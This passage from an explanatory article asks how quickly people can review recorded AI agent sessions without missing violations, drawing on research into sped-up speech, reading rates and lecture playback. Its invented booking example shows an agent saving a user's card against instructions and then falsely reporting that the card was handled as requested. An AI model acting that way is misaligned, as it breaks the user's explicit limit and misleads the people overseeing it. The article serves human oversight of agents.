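# How Fast Can People Review Recorded AI Agent Sessions Before They Miss Violations?

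## What does a reviewer of a recorded agent session have to do?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing. It opens web pages, fills in forms, runs commands and in some cases makes telephone calls. Agents usually leave a record of all this, and the companies that deploy them and the institutes that test them have people review the records to find out whether an agent did something it had no permission to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that many of its own records run past 10,000 words, so reviewers will want to go faster than the natural pace of reading or playback. How much accuracy they lose by speeding up depends on what they have to get out of the record, as a small example shows.

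### A booking with one bad step

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a return train from Leeds to Edinburgh for Friday, to spend no more than £90, and not to let the website store the card details. The agent finishes in four minutes. An invented and much shortened record of the run might look like this:

| Step | Text record | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: return ticket, Leeds to Edinburgh, Friday, at most £90; do not store the card details | Empty browser window |
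| 2 | Reasoning: the rail company's own site should list every fare | The site's home page |
| 3 | Command: `search(from="Leeds", to="Edinburgh", day="Fri")`. Output: 14 trains, cheapest return £71.40 | A list of trains scrolls past |
| 4 | Command: `select(train="09:15")`. Output: seat held for ten minutes | Fare page with a countdown |
| 5 | Command: `fill(name, email)`. Output: accepted | A form fills itself in |
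| 6 | Reasoning: payment comes next; the card details must not stay on the site | Payment page loads |
| 7 | Command: `pay(card="...4417", amount=71.40, save_card=true)`. Output: payment accepted | Payment page for two seconds, with a small ticked box under the button |
| 8 | Final message: ticket booked for £71.40, card handled as requested | Confirmation page |

The agent breaks the instruction at step 7. The evidence is a single command argument in the text, `save_card=true`, and a box on the screen that the website had ticked in advance and the agent never cleared. Everything around that step looks fine, because the agent repeats the rule correctly in its reasoning at step 6 and reports in its final message that all is in order.

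A *session* is the whole run, from instruction to final message, and its *transcript* is the text record. The UK AI Security Institute uses "transcript" in the same way, for a log that holds the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (commands that the model issues to other software) and their outputs. One of the nine models in the institute's collection of 6,390 transcripts left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty, so a reviewer of that model has to work out what happened from the commands and outputs.

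The *screen recording* is either continuous video or a series of screenshots. In step 7, video shows the ticked box for two seconds, while a program that takes one screenshot after each action might capture only the confirmation page.

A *violation* is an action that breaks the instruction, a rule or a limit the agent was under. Whether `save_card=true` is a violation depends on the session, because in another session the user might have wanted it. The reviewer therefore can't identify violations from the actions alone, and has to remember the instruction, sometimes for a long time, and check each action against it.

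Three measures describe how well a reviewer does this. *Coverage* is the share of the record that the reviewer looks at or hears. *Hit rate* is the share of the violations present that the reviewer notices, and *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Suppose a reviewer goes through 200 sessions, 10 of which contain a violation (a *prevalence* of 5%), and flags 7 of those 10 along with 19 of the 190 harmless ones. The hit rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Even at these rates, only 7 of the 26 flagged sessions contain a violation. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who flagged every session would have a hit rate of 100%.

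### Catching the words, following the story, checking it

A reviewer might do any of three things with the booking session, and much of the confusion about safe review speeds comes from treating them as the same task.

The least demanding task is to identify the words. Speech researchers call this *intelligibility* and test it by having listeners repeat or write down what they hear. *Comprehension* is understanding what a passage is about, and researchers usually test it by asking questions afterwards. *Techniques, Perception, and Applications of Time-Compressed Speech* (Arons, 1992), a review of four decades of work on speeded recordings, distinguishes the two because speed impairs them at different points. In early studies, listeners could still make out single, well-learned words at about ten times normal speed, but they could comprehend connected speech only up to about twice normal speed.

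*Verification* is checking a record closely enough to say whether it contains a violation. A reviewer of the booking session could pass a comprehension test on where the traveller was going, what the ticket cost and whether the payment went through, and still believe that the website had not kept the card. The better the reviewer followed the story, the more likely this mistake becomes, because the mistaken belief comes from the final message. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, similarly distinguishes two tasks in overseeing an agent, which are tracing and understanding what it did and evaluating whether it did the task correctly. People can manage the first and fail at the second. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who were shown an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

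Nearly all the research on speed concerns words and stories. The standard estimate of adult reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies. It included only studies of people reading for comprehension or for fun, and deliberately excluded proofreading. That was sensible for its purpose, but it means that the best-known number in the field is the speed at which people follow a text.

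Some old reading tests that Brysbaert describes hint at how much checking for errors slows reading. In the Chapman-Cook test, students read 30-word paragraphs, each with a word near the end that spoiled the sense, and ticked that word off. They read about 309 words per minute. The Michigan test had the same design but harder material, and freshmen read 212 words per minute. On the similar Minnesota test, students read 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The psychologist Tinker, who worked mostly with the Chapman-Cook test, argued in 1939 against using the other two because they made readers trade speed against accuracy, which suggests that their spoiling words were too hard to notice in normal reading. Those two tests also used harder texts and ran longer, so the whole drop can't be attributed to checking. Even so, the students had an easier task than a session reviewer, because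 they knew that every paragraph contained exactly one error and roughly where it would be.

### Units and conversions

Speech and reading speeds are both commonly measured in *words per minute*. *Playback speed* is the original duration divided by the played duration, so 2x halves the time. The word rate at a given playback speed depends on how fast the speaker talks. Arons gives 130 to 200 words per minute as the normal range for spoken English, so a recording played at 2x delivers 260 to 400.

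Phoneticians often prefer *syllables per second* because words vary so much in length. *Measuring Tempo*, a chapter on the measurement of speech rate, calls the word useless as a unit except for very long texts. Syllable counts, however, depend on whether one counts the dictionary form or the actual pronunciation. The chapter's example is a German sentence with ten syllables in its dictionary form and eight as people say it, so over two seconds the rate is either five syllables per second or four. For English, 1.4 to 1.5 syllables per word is a convenient rough estimate, but the ratio varies with the kind of speech, and news texts have more syllables per word than interviews. In measurements relayed by Gerry Stefanatos in *Re: Statistics for word rate in natural speech*, a message to a mailing list on hearing research, young adults reading aloud averaged 4.69 syllables per second and 219.9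 words per minute, or just under 1.3 syllables per word.

Older studies state speed as *percent compression*, and here there is a trap. Arons writes that 50% compression is a doubling of speed and 20% compression a fivefold increase, so the percentage is the share of the original time that remains. Other authors mean the share they removed. The conversions are

speed = 1 / (share of time kept) = 1 / (1 − share of time removed),

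and the two conventions agree only at 50%. When Arons reports that students preferred 82% compression, the speech was running at a mild 1.2x; on the other convention it would have been more than 5x. Brysbaert, describing a different experiment, glosses 45% compression as nearly twice the normal rate, which makes sense only if 45% is what the experimenters took away.

For a speaker at 150 words per minute, and 1.45 syllables per word, the units line up as follows:

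| Playback speed | Words per minute | Syllables per second | Time kept | Time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 150 | 3.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.25x | 188 | 4.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5x | 225 | 5.4 | 67% | 33% |
| 2x | 300 | 7.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 3x | 450 | 10.9 | 33% | 67% |
| 5x | 750 | 18.1 | 20% | 80% |

Developers measure written transcripts in *tokens*, the pieces into which a language model splits text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, checked this rule against ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and call it an oversimplification. With the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, the 5,000 most common English words average well above 0.75 words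 per token. With those for DeepSeek and Mistral, the average is nearer 0.6 for the 10,000 most common words and between 0.35 and 0.45 for words drawn at random from a large dictionary.

The ratio of words to tokens is less certain for code. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Tokenizer Blindspots That Break Production LLM Systems* (2026), puts code at 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as prose. Roberts and colleagues measured characters per token and found Python code about level with essays, which is better evidence, though it comes from a single code library. Part of the difficulty may be that code doesn't divide neatly into words. `save_card=true` contains no space, so a word counter treats it as one word, but a tokenizer probably splits it into several tokens, and a reader has to take in the setting, the thing it applies to and the value. Three quarters of a word per token is a reasonable estimate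 for an agent's English commentary, but for commands and outputs, a token count gives only a very rough estimate of reading time.

### Why research on speech bears on this

Some recorded sessions contain speech, such as an agent's phone calls with a company's customers or a screen recording with spoken narration. A reviewer can also have a speech synthesizer read a written transcript aloud. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study* points out that blind people and people with low vision have long used audio to get through text.

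Experiments on fast speech apply only indirectly to transcripts that people read. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read and listen to matched texts. Listening comprehension held up at 270 words per minute but had dropped steeply by 315, and the same people averaged 269 when reading at their own pace. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that reading and listening are under the same time constraints. If that is right, the limit is in how fast people process language, not in hearing or vision, and experiments on fast speech can be used to estimate how quickly a person can take in prose either way. The speed of an inner voice does not seem to be the limit, at least if that voice runs at the pace of actual speech, because *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* found that people who articulate faster do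 not read faster.

The estimate only covers how fast people can follow connected prose. A transcript is often half commands and machine output, and there is no reason to think people process these as fast as an essay. Unlike a listener, a reader can also go back to step 1 to check the instruction or skip a list of fourteen trains.

### Speeding up, skipping and delegating

Two of the three ways to review a record faster are *speeding up* and *skipping*. Speeding up covers the whole record but gives each part less time. At 2x, the payment page in the booking session stays on screen for one second instead of two. Skipping gives some parts their normal time and others none. Skipping is much easier with text than with audio. *Interactively Skimming Recorded Speech* (Arons, 1994) explains that sound is fleeting, so a listener can't scan it by eye like a page.

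The two can cost the same time and have quite different results. If a violation is equally likely to sit anywhere in the record, the reviewer's overall hit rate is

overall hit rate = coverage × hit rate on the part covered.

A reviewer who reads 40% of a transcript and notices 70% of the violations in that part will find 28% of all the violations. Playing a recording at 2x takes as long as playing a random half of it at normal speed, and it catches more violations if the hit rate at 2x is more than half the hit rate at 1x. More generally, playing at speed *s* is better than skipping at random if the hit rate stays above 1/*s* of its normal value. Skipping can work better than this comparison suggests, because few reviewers skip at random. One who knows that card details matter will go straight to the payment page and have time to look at it slowly.

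*Delegating* means having something else, usually software, go through the record and point the person to the suspicious parts. The UK AI Security Institute did this with its 6,390 transcripts. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then ran keyword searches and had another language model label messages in a subset of the transcripts. One search found a stock refusal phrase in 30% of one model's transcripts, a figure nobody would have worked out by hand. But the staff knew to search for refusals because they had already seen them while reading. In the booking session, a search for "card" would bring up steps 1, 6, 7 and 8, two of which are reassuring. The reviewer would still have to read the command at step 7 and see what it did.

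## How fast can speech be played and still be understood?

The simplest way to shorten a recording is to run it faster, but doubling the speed also doubles every frequency, so voices come out an octave higher and, as Arons notes, become harder to understand. Since the 1950s, engineers have worked on ways to shorten speech without changing its pitch. The speed limits that researchers measure depend partly on how well the software does this.

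### Taking time out of speech

Speech contains more repetition than listeners need. A man's vowel, for example, is a nearly identical waveform repeated about 100 times per second. In 1950 Miller and Licklider found that switching speech off at short, regular intervals could remove large parts of the signal with little effect on intelligibility. Garvey then cut pieces out of audio tape by hand and spliced the rest together, and Fairbanks modified a tape recorder to do the same automatically. To double the speed with this *sampling method*, the machine might keep 30 milliseconds of sound, drop the next 30, and repeat. Arons says that each kept piece should last at least about 15 milliseconds, to hold one full cycle of the voice, but less than a single speech sound. The machine cuts at fixed intervals regardless of the sound, so the waveforms seldom line up at the joins, and listeners hear the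 mismatches as burbling.

*Overlap-add* methods repair the joins. The program cuts the recording into overlapping frames and lays them down closer together than it found them, so that at 2x, frames that began 20 milliseconds apart in the original begin about 10 milliseconds apart in the copy. Before fixing a frame in place, it slides the frame back and forth a little. At each position *k* it computes how well the frame *y* matches the end *x* of the sound already laid down:

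match(*k*) = Σ *x*(*n* + *k*) · *y*(*n*), usually scaled for loudness.

The program picks the position where the two pieces match best and fades one into the other. The peaks of the voice line up, so the program has in effect removed whole cycles. At 2x, a vowel of twelve cycles shrinks to six, and its pitch stays the same. A variant called PSOLA first marks each cycle of the voice and cuts at the marks. Most early experiments on fast speech used sampling machines, whereas recent ones mostly use PSOLA, so the older limits may be somewhat too low for today's players.

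These methods shorten everything in the same proportion, which people don't do when they talk fast. (They also can't go very far. Arons puts the most a talker can manage at about 70% of the normal duration, or 1.4x.) Toong tried deleting 50 to 90% of each vowel, up to half of each consonant and up to all of the silence, and found that removing the silence completely was a mistake. Mach1, a method from the late 1990s, imitates fast talkers more closely. It estimates from moment to moment how much the speech stands out in loudness and how quickly the sound is changing, and combines the two into a number called tension. For a target speed *R*,

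local speed = *R* + (1 − *R*) × tension, but never below 1.

With a target speed of 3x, a stretch of average tension (0) plays at 3x, a heavily stressed syllable with a tension of 1 plays at normal speed, and a pause with a tension of −0.5 plays at 4x.

### Lost words or lost time?

In 1969 Foulke and Sticht reviewed experiments in which people heard speeded passages and then answered questions about them. *Word intelligibility decrements and the comprehension of time-compressed speech* (Heiman, Leo and colleagues, 1986) reports their conclusions. Comprehension falls at a moderate rate between 175 and about 275 words per minute, and faster beyond that. But listeners can identify more than 90% of single words at speeds up to 2x. Because listeners still seemed to recognise the words, Foulke and Sticht attributed the loss of comprehension to short-term memory. On their view, the words arrive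 faster than listeners can put them together.

Heiman and colleagues thought that trouble recognizing words did explain why fast speech is hard to understand. Researchers had measured the intelligibility of single words by playing one and then waiting for an answer. In a passage the next word arrives at once, so a listener who needs a moment longer to recognize a word doesn't have that time.

In their first experiment, 200 students listened to two simple 500-word stories, recorded at 175 words per minute, and answered 20 short questions on each. The equipment cut 30-millisecond pieces out of the sound. For half the students, it left silent gaps in their place, so the story took as long as before. For the other half, it closed the gaps, which is ordinary time compression.

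| Sound removed | Speed with gaps closed | Words per minute | Correct, gaps left in | Correct, gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1x | 175 | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 33% | 1.5x | 262 | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| 43% | 1.75x | about 305 | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 2x | 350 | 87.0% | 70.6% |
| 60% | 2.5x | 437 | 82.8% | 24.3% |

Comprehension declines gradually up to 2x speed, with no sudden change at 275 words per minute, and then drops sharply. Scores also fell from the beginning of a story to its end, and they fell more steeply when more sound was missing. This happened even when the gaps where sound had been removed were left in. Heiman and colleagues take the decline as a sign of mishearing, because a word misheard early on misleads the listener about the words that follow. Another 80 students, who answered the questions in reverse order, showed the same decline, so it wasn't caused by fatigue with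 the questions.

In the second experiment, 44 students heard common words one at a time, and a burst of noise followed some of the words a tenth of a second after they ended. At normal speed, the noise made no significant difference (94.5% correct without it, 91.7% with it). At 2x, it lowered the score from 68.3% to 53.7%. The students were evidently still processing the compressed words when the noise began.

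When students got a word wrong at 2x speed, they marked it as unintelligible only 18% of the time and otherwise wrote down a different word. This is a concern for anyone who reviews recordings at speed, because a reviewer who hears the wrong word, rather than noticing a gap, has no reason to rewind.

Still, lack of time could explain much of the drop in scores. At the highest setting, both groups lost the same 60% of the sound. Compared with scores for the intact story, scores were about 10 points lower for students who heard it at its original duration and about 66 points lower for those who heard it with the gaps closed. Most of the drop therefore came from closing the gaps. The experiments are evidence against the idea that listeners identify every word and only then run out of memory, but they are consistent with the idea that identifying a word takes time and fast speech doesn't allow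 enough of it.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In an experiment by Gerber that Arons describes, listeners heard speech at 4x with a different quarter of the signal in each ear, and at 2x with the same half in both. They received half the signal either way, but understood the 2x version significantly better. Wingfield and Nolan let people stop a recording whenever they liked and repeat what they had heard. People stopped after an average of 3 seconds at normal speed and 1.7 seconds at about 1.7x, so they were taking in roughly the same number of words at a time. They tended to stop at the boundaries of phrases. *Listening to fast speech* found that a meaningful sentence helped young adults detect a target word at both compressed rates, but helped older adults at the intermediate rate and not at the fastest. This suggests that the older listeners' grasp of the sentence's meaning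 was lagging behind the sound.

This is also a reason to be cautious with players that trim pauses. Arons reports that one early system cut recordings to between 50 and 75% of their length by removing only silence. But listeners use the pauses between clauses to understand what they have just heard, and many find speech without them exhausting.

### Where the words stop coming through

The limit is much higher for single sentences than for stories. Versfeld and Dreschler (2002), in *The relationship between the intelligibility of time-compressed speech and speech in noise*, had 14 young adults with normal hearing repeat Dutch sentences of eight or nine syllables, such as "the ball flew over the fence". If a listener repeated every word exactly, the next sentence was about 18% faster, and after any mistake it was slower by the same step. This procedure estimates the rate at which people repeat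 half the sentences perfectly, which was 12.5 syllables per second for a female speaker and 12.8 for a male one.

Of the two speakers, the woman spoke at 3.6 syllables per second and the man at 4.6. The listeners reached their limit at about 3.5x with her and 2.8x with him, which is roughly 13 syllables per second in both cases. A rule such as "never above 2x" therefore allows different syllable rates depending on who is talking.

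A reviewer would also want to work well below the 50% threshold, because at that speed listeners get at least one word wrong in half of the sentences. Brungart and Iyer, in *Time-Compressed Speech Perception with Speech and Noise Maskers*, interpret the same Dutch results as showing near-perfect performance up to roughly 8 syllables per second.

In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023) had 14 young listeners repeat sped-up everyday sentences and scored the share of keywords they got right. The sentences had been recorded slowly and clearly, at 2.5 syllables per second. On average, listeners got 99.8% of the keywords right at 6.6 syllables per second and 41.9% at 15.6. Individual scores at the faster rate ranged from 12.5% to 84.4%.

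In the slower of these conditions, Gransier and colleagues removed 60% of the duration and their listeners missed almost nothing, because the speech had been slow to begin with. Heiman and colleagues had concluded that comprehension depends on the share of sound removed, with serious trouble once it passes half, and that the word rate matters little. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since PSOLA makes better cuts than a 1986 speech compressor and repeating a sentence is easier than answering questions about a story. Still, the newer result makes it unlikely that removing more than half of the sound is enough by itself to make speech incomprehensible.

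Noise lowers all these limits. Brungart and Iyer's nine listeners picked out a colour and a number from phrases of the form "Ready Baron, go to blue four now". In quiet, their scores fell little or not at all up to about 3x and were still 60% at 4.5x. When noise or a second voice was as loud as the speaker, scores began to fall at 1.8x. Even in noise, speeding up by 20 to 30% did not lower scores any further, so that is a reasonable speed for reviewing an agent's telephone call with a customer in a busy street. Age lowers the limits too. Versfeld and Dreschler found that older people with normal hearing did worse than young people, even after correcting for the older group's slightly weaker hearing.

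### Silences and the brain-rhythm account

Inserting silence into speech that is too fast to understand makes it easier to follow again. Gransier and colleagues started with sentences at 15.6 syllables per second and added a tenth of a second of silence after every syllable. The syllables stayed as short as before but arrived at 6.1 per second, and listeners understood on average 23 percentage points more of the keywords. Some gained 50 points, and a few did worse than without the silences.

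*Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* (Ghitza, 2014) used this effect to look for a general limit. Eight students listened to seven-digit telephone numbers and typed the last four digits. Without added silence, they scored 99% at 2x, 96% at 3x and 91% at 4x. Ghitza places the limit at 3x, which was about 9 syllables per second for this speaker.

Ghitza then compressed the spoken numbers by factors of 4 to 8, cut the result into equal packets, and played nine packets per second with silence in between. He varied the packet length at each compression factor. At every factor, accuracy held up until a packet contained about 330 milliseconds of the original speech, the length of one uncompressed syllable for this speaker, and fell when it contained more. This was true even though packets holding the same amount of speech were half as long at 8x as at 4x. Playing more than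 nine packets per second reduced accuracy. The limit was nine syllables per second in every arrangement he tested.

He attributes this to a slow rhythm in the brain's hearing areas, called *theta*, of roughly four to nine cycles per second. At ordinary speaking rates, each cycle lines up with one syllable and marks off a window of time in which faster rhythms pick out the individual sounds. When syllables arrive faster than theta can cycle, the windows no longer line up with them and the listener can't make out the words. Inserting silences helps by slowing the packets to a rate that theta can follow.

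The evidence for this account is weaker than its precise figure suggests. Ghitza measured typed digits, not brain activity, and the break at 3x is a fall from 96% to 91%, with eight listeners and one speaker. Versfeld and Dreschler's listeners repeated half their sentences perfectly at over 12 syllables per second, which shouldn't be possible if nine per second were a hard limit, though Ghitza does allow that theta fades out gradually at the top of its range. A simpler explanation may be that the inserted silences just give listeners time to finish processing one syllable before the next arrives, as the noise bursts in the 1986 experiment suggest. Gransier and colleagues point to older work by Massaro, who found that people have trouble telling short vowels apart when the silence between them falls below 80 to 160 milliseconds.

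*Effects of speech periodicity and speech rate on auditory-motor coupling* (Kwon, Lubinus and colleagues, 2026) found that sentences with less regular timing were easier to understand. This goes against one of the account's predictions, that evenly spaced syllables should be easier because a rhythm in the brain has to lock on to them. In the study, 57 German speakers repeated 300 sentences played at average rates from 5 to 17.5 syllables per second while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Faster sentences were harder to understand, and the advantage of irregular timing shrank as the rate went up and was gone at 17.5. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the unevenness of natural speech carries information about phrasing and emphasis.

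They also found that theta activity in the brain's hearing areas and in the areas that control speaking became more closely linked as speech got faster and comprehension fell. At the high rates, people understood more when the link was weaker.

This weakens the case for rhythm as the *cause* of a limit near nine syllables per second, but it doesn't refute the idea of such a limit, because Kwon and colleagues compared sentences that differed naturally in regularity. The more regular recordings may have been harder for some other reason, such as hastier pronunciation, although the analysis did correct for speaking rate and the amount of compression. In earlier experiments that re-timed the same speech, regular timing was easier to understand than random timing but harder than natural timing. Hertrich, Dietrich and Ackermann (2013), in *How can audiovisual pathways enhance the temporal resolution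 of time-compressed speech*, argue that the brain's hearing areas can follow the rise and fall of extremely fast speech, so the bottleneck for sighted people probably lies later, in a temporary store where new speech sounds overwrite earlier ones. Foulke and Sticht proposed something similar in 1969.

Whichever explanation is right, inserting silences doesn't save listeners any time. Gransier and colleagues' repackaged sentences ran at about 2.4 times the original pace, and listeners missed at least a third of the keywords. With plain compression to about the same pace, listeners understood 99.8% of the keywords.

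### The limits on one scale

The table converts each result at 1.45 syllables per word. The studies of passages and of synthetic speech originally reported words per minute, and most of the others reported syllables per second. The rate for Brungart and Iyer assumes nine syllables per phrase. The last two rows come from research on practice and on blind listeners, which the next part covers.

| Result | Task | Syllables per second | Words per minute |
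|---|---|---|---|
| Foulke and Sticht: comprehension starts to fall faster | Questions about a passage | 6.6 | 275 |
| Heiman and colleagues: 71% correct | Questions about a story | 8.5 | 350 |
| Heiman and colleagues: 24% correct | Questions about a story | 10.6 | 437 |
| Gransier and colleagues: 99.8% correct | Keywords in a sentence | 6.6 | 273 |
| Gransier and colleagues: 41.9% correct | Keywords in a sentence | 15.6 | 646 |
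| Ghitza: accuracy begins to break | Last four digits of a number | 9 | 372 |
| Versfeld and Dreschler: 50% correct | Every word of a sentence | 12.5 | 517 |
| Brungart and Iyer: 60% correct | One colour and one number | 22.5 | 931 |
| Average volunteer's limit | Short synthetic questions | 7.2 | 298 |
| Highest rates for trained blind listeners | Synthetic speech | about 20 | 828 |

The conversion is rough. With the lower ratio from Stefanatos, about 1.28, Versfeld and Dreschler's threshold would be 586 words per minute instead of 517. Several of the studies used Dutch sentences, so their English word counts are only nominal equivalents. But errors of this size can't explain a range from 275 to over 900 words per minute.

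Much of the range comes from the studies using different thresholds. The figures of 9 and 6.6 syllables per second mark where performance starts to decline, and 12.5 marks where it has fallen by half. The length of the material also matters. A nine-syllable sentence ends before memory fills up, and listeners can then think about it for as long as they like, whereas a story continues while they are still thinking. This is presumably why listeners at around 275 words per minute can catch practically every word in single sentences, while their comprehension of long passages is already declining.

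The tolerable rate also depends on how much the listener has to get from the sound itself. Brungart and Iyer's listeners knew the whole phrase in advance except for one of four colours and one of eight numbers, and they tolerated the highest rate of any group. Expectations can also mislead. In the large online study of listening rates behind the table's figure of 298, one question was "Do candles give milk?", and only 53% of answers were right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that people heard "cows", although they had only 32 answers to go on. An agent's transcript read aloud would mix predictable commentary with file names and amounts of money that listeners couldn't guess from context. None of these thresholds was measured on such material, and they are probably too high for the unpredictable parts.

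### Does practice raise the limit?

People adjust to fast speech quickly. In the early studies that Arons reviews, Voor and Miller found that listeners adapted within minutes, and Orr and colleagues found that listeners could tolerate 2x speed without training and substantially higher speeds after 8 to 10 hours of it. Beasley reported that after about half an hour of fast speech, people were uncomfortable going back to normal speed.

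Listeners get better at understanding sped-up speech quickly enough to measure over a handful of sentences. *Speech Perception in Older Adults* measured this learning with ten sentences played at a little over 2x, using the first two as a baseline and tracking the rate of improvement over the other eight. Rotman, Lavie and Banai (2019) cite earlier work in which people who improved quickly on such sentences also better understood naturally fast talkers. This doesn't necessarily mean that training on one helps with the other, since some people may simply be good at both.

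After that, listeners seem to stop improving, at least within a session. Versfeld and Dreschler gave their listeners practice lists first and found no significant improvement over the rest of an hour, and Gransier and colleagues found none between a first test and a second. A reviewer who is new to 2x should probably not judge it by the first few minutes, but an afternoon of practice is unlikely to raise the fastest speed they can understand by much.

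Years of practice may help people understand faster speech, and the best evidence comes from people who use screen readers, programs that read aloud what is on a computer's screen. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) tested 1,409 online volunteers, 268 of them visually impaired, with a synthetic voice. The volunteers picked the word they had heard from a list of rhyming words, answered yes-or-no questions, and typed out sentences of about five words. Each volunteer first heard six items at a medium speed. Those who got all six right, apart from small typing errors, moved to a faster speed, and the others moved to a slower one. After three rounds, the test assigned each volunteer a limit.

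The average limit was 298 words per minute. Visually impaired people averaged 301 and sighted people 297, but these averages don't show a strong effect of age. In Bragg and colleagues' statistical model, visual impairment goes with a higher limit among young people, and this advantage shrinks with each year of age until it disappears at around 35. The advantage seems to depend on how early people started using a screen reader and how long they have used one. For a visually impaired 30-year-old, each further year of use goes with an increase of about 1.3 points on the voice's 100-point speed scale, or roughly nine words per minute. People who started using screen readers at a younger age also had higher limits. Being a native English speaker made more difference than being visually impaired.

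These are correlations among volunteers, and people who find fast speech easy may be more likely to start using screen readers early. Nine people, six of them blind, answered everything correctly at the voice's highest speed. The other three were sighted and did not use a screen reader, so a few people can evidently understand speech that fast without that practice.

Trained blind listeners can understand speech at the highest rates on record. Hertrich and colleagues report that blind listeners can learn to understand synthetic speech at more than 16 syllables per second, and in some cases up to about 20, compared with 4 to 8 for ordinary speech. People who lost their sight late in life can learn to do this too. In brain scans, the skill was associated with activity in the area that normally handles vision. Hertrich and colleagues hypothesize that this area supplies a timing signal that marks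 the syllables, and that sighted people can't use it in the same way because they need it for seeing. None of these studies trained sighted adults for years to see whether they could catch up. The findings also concern following speech rather than checking what it says.

Few listeners can be trusted to set their own speed limit. The test in Bragg and colleagues' study slowed the voice only for people who had just made mistakes, but many sighted participants objected that it had played too slowly for them. One wrote, "I'm insulted that it spoke slowly."

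## How much do people learn from recordings played at double speed?

Recorded lectures are closer to agent sessions than single sentences are, because they run for many minutes and combine speech with something to watch on screen. Psychologists have played lectures at different speeds and quizzed viewers afterwards, and several of these experiments found little or no drop in quiz scores at speeds up to 2x.

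### Two lectures at four speeds

In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 231 students to watch two recorded lectures at one of four speeds, with 57 to 59 students at each speed. At normal speed, the lecture on real estate appraisals lasted about 13 minutes and the one on the Roman Empire about 14 and a half. The videos showed slides with the lecturer at the side and had no captions. The researchers told students not to pause the videos or take notes. After each lecture, the students predicted their score and then answered 20 multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. A week later they answered 20 more.

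| Speed | Words per minute | Predicted score | Score at once | Score after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 157–166 | 54% | 65% | 59% |
| 1.5x | 234–249 | 49% | 60% | 54% |
| 2x | 314–332 | 48% | 62% | 53% |
| 2.5x | 393–416 | 43% | 55% | 50% |

Only the difference between 1x and 2.5x was statistically significant. Another 123 students took the tests without watching the lectures and scored 41%, so people learned something even at 2.5x. Murphy and colleagues conclude that speeds up to 2x reduce learning only slightly. But at 2x, both lectures were well above 275 words per minute, the rate at which Foulke and Sticht found that comprehension started to fall faster.

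The experiment could easily have missed a real loss at 2x, though. With fewer than 60 students at each speed, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points between two speeds, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The measured loss at 2x was three points on the immediate test and six points after a week. Scores varied so widely that the true effect on the immediate test could be anything from a loss of eight points to a gain of two.

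A reviewer could also use the time saved at 2x to watch the recording again. Murphy and colleagues tested this with 106 students. Those who watched a lecture twice in a row at 2x scored 63%, and those who watched once at 1x scored 64%. In another experiment, students watched at 2x and then again at 2x a week later, just before the test. They scored 63%, compared with 55% for students who had watched once at 1x a week before the test, but they may have done better because they had just seen the lecture.

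Another 108 students watched each lecture twice in a row, once at 1x and once at 2x. They scored 65% if the 1x viewing came first and 60% if it came second, no better than other students who watched only once, at 1x. The comparison is rough because these were different groups. Still, if a whole extra viewing doesn't raise scores, the quiz is not very sensitive to how much time people have with the material, so the fact that scores held up at 2x is less reassuring.

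### Who loses more, and when

Some people can also lose much more than the average. In *The effect of video playback speed on learning and mind-wandering*, Murphy, Hoover and Castel (2023) showed the appraisal lecture at 0.75x, 1x or 2x to 148 people aged 18 to 25 and 178 people aged 64 to 94. Speed made no significant difference to the younger group's scores, but the older group's scores fell as the speed rose. Faster playback also seemed to reduce mind-wandering, which may partly compensate young viewers for having less time to take things in.

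Working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, may also matter. Chung, Nam and Hong (2026), in *When fast becomes too fast*, had 38 Korean students, all used to fast playback, watch six-minute YouTube videos at speeds from 0.75x to 2x and then fill in blanks about the content. Faster playback lowered scores only in the half with weaker working memory. With just 19 people in each half, this is suggestive at best, but a company that sets one playback speed for all its reviewers should expect some to do worse than the average.

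The most favourable results for fast playback come from Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions*. In four experiments with students, they compared sound alone with sound plus text or pictures, and found no impairment at speeds up to 2.5x. Visuals such as slides helped, especially at higher speeds, and text helped slightly more than pictures at every speed. Telephone calls, text messages and email notifications made no difference at 1x or 2x, but this finding does not cover 2.5x. Chen and colleagues still advise against going above 2x.

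### What the pooled results show

Two meta-analyses from 2025 combine experiments like these and reach less comfortable conclusions. Because each experiment has its own test, a meta-analysis first converts the results to a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score at the faster speed − average score at normal speed) / *SD*.

*SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary within the groups. *J* is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9) for *N* people in total, and is close to 1 in all but tiny studies. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, a *g* of −0.41 is a loss of about 8 points. The average fast viewer would then score higher than only about a third of the normal-speed group.

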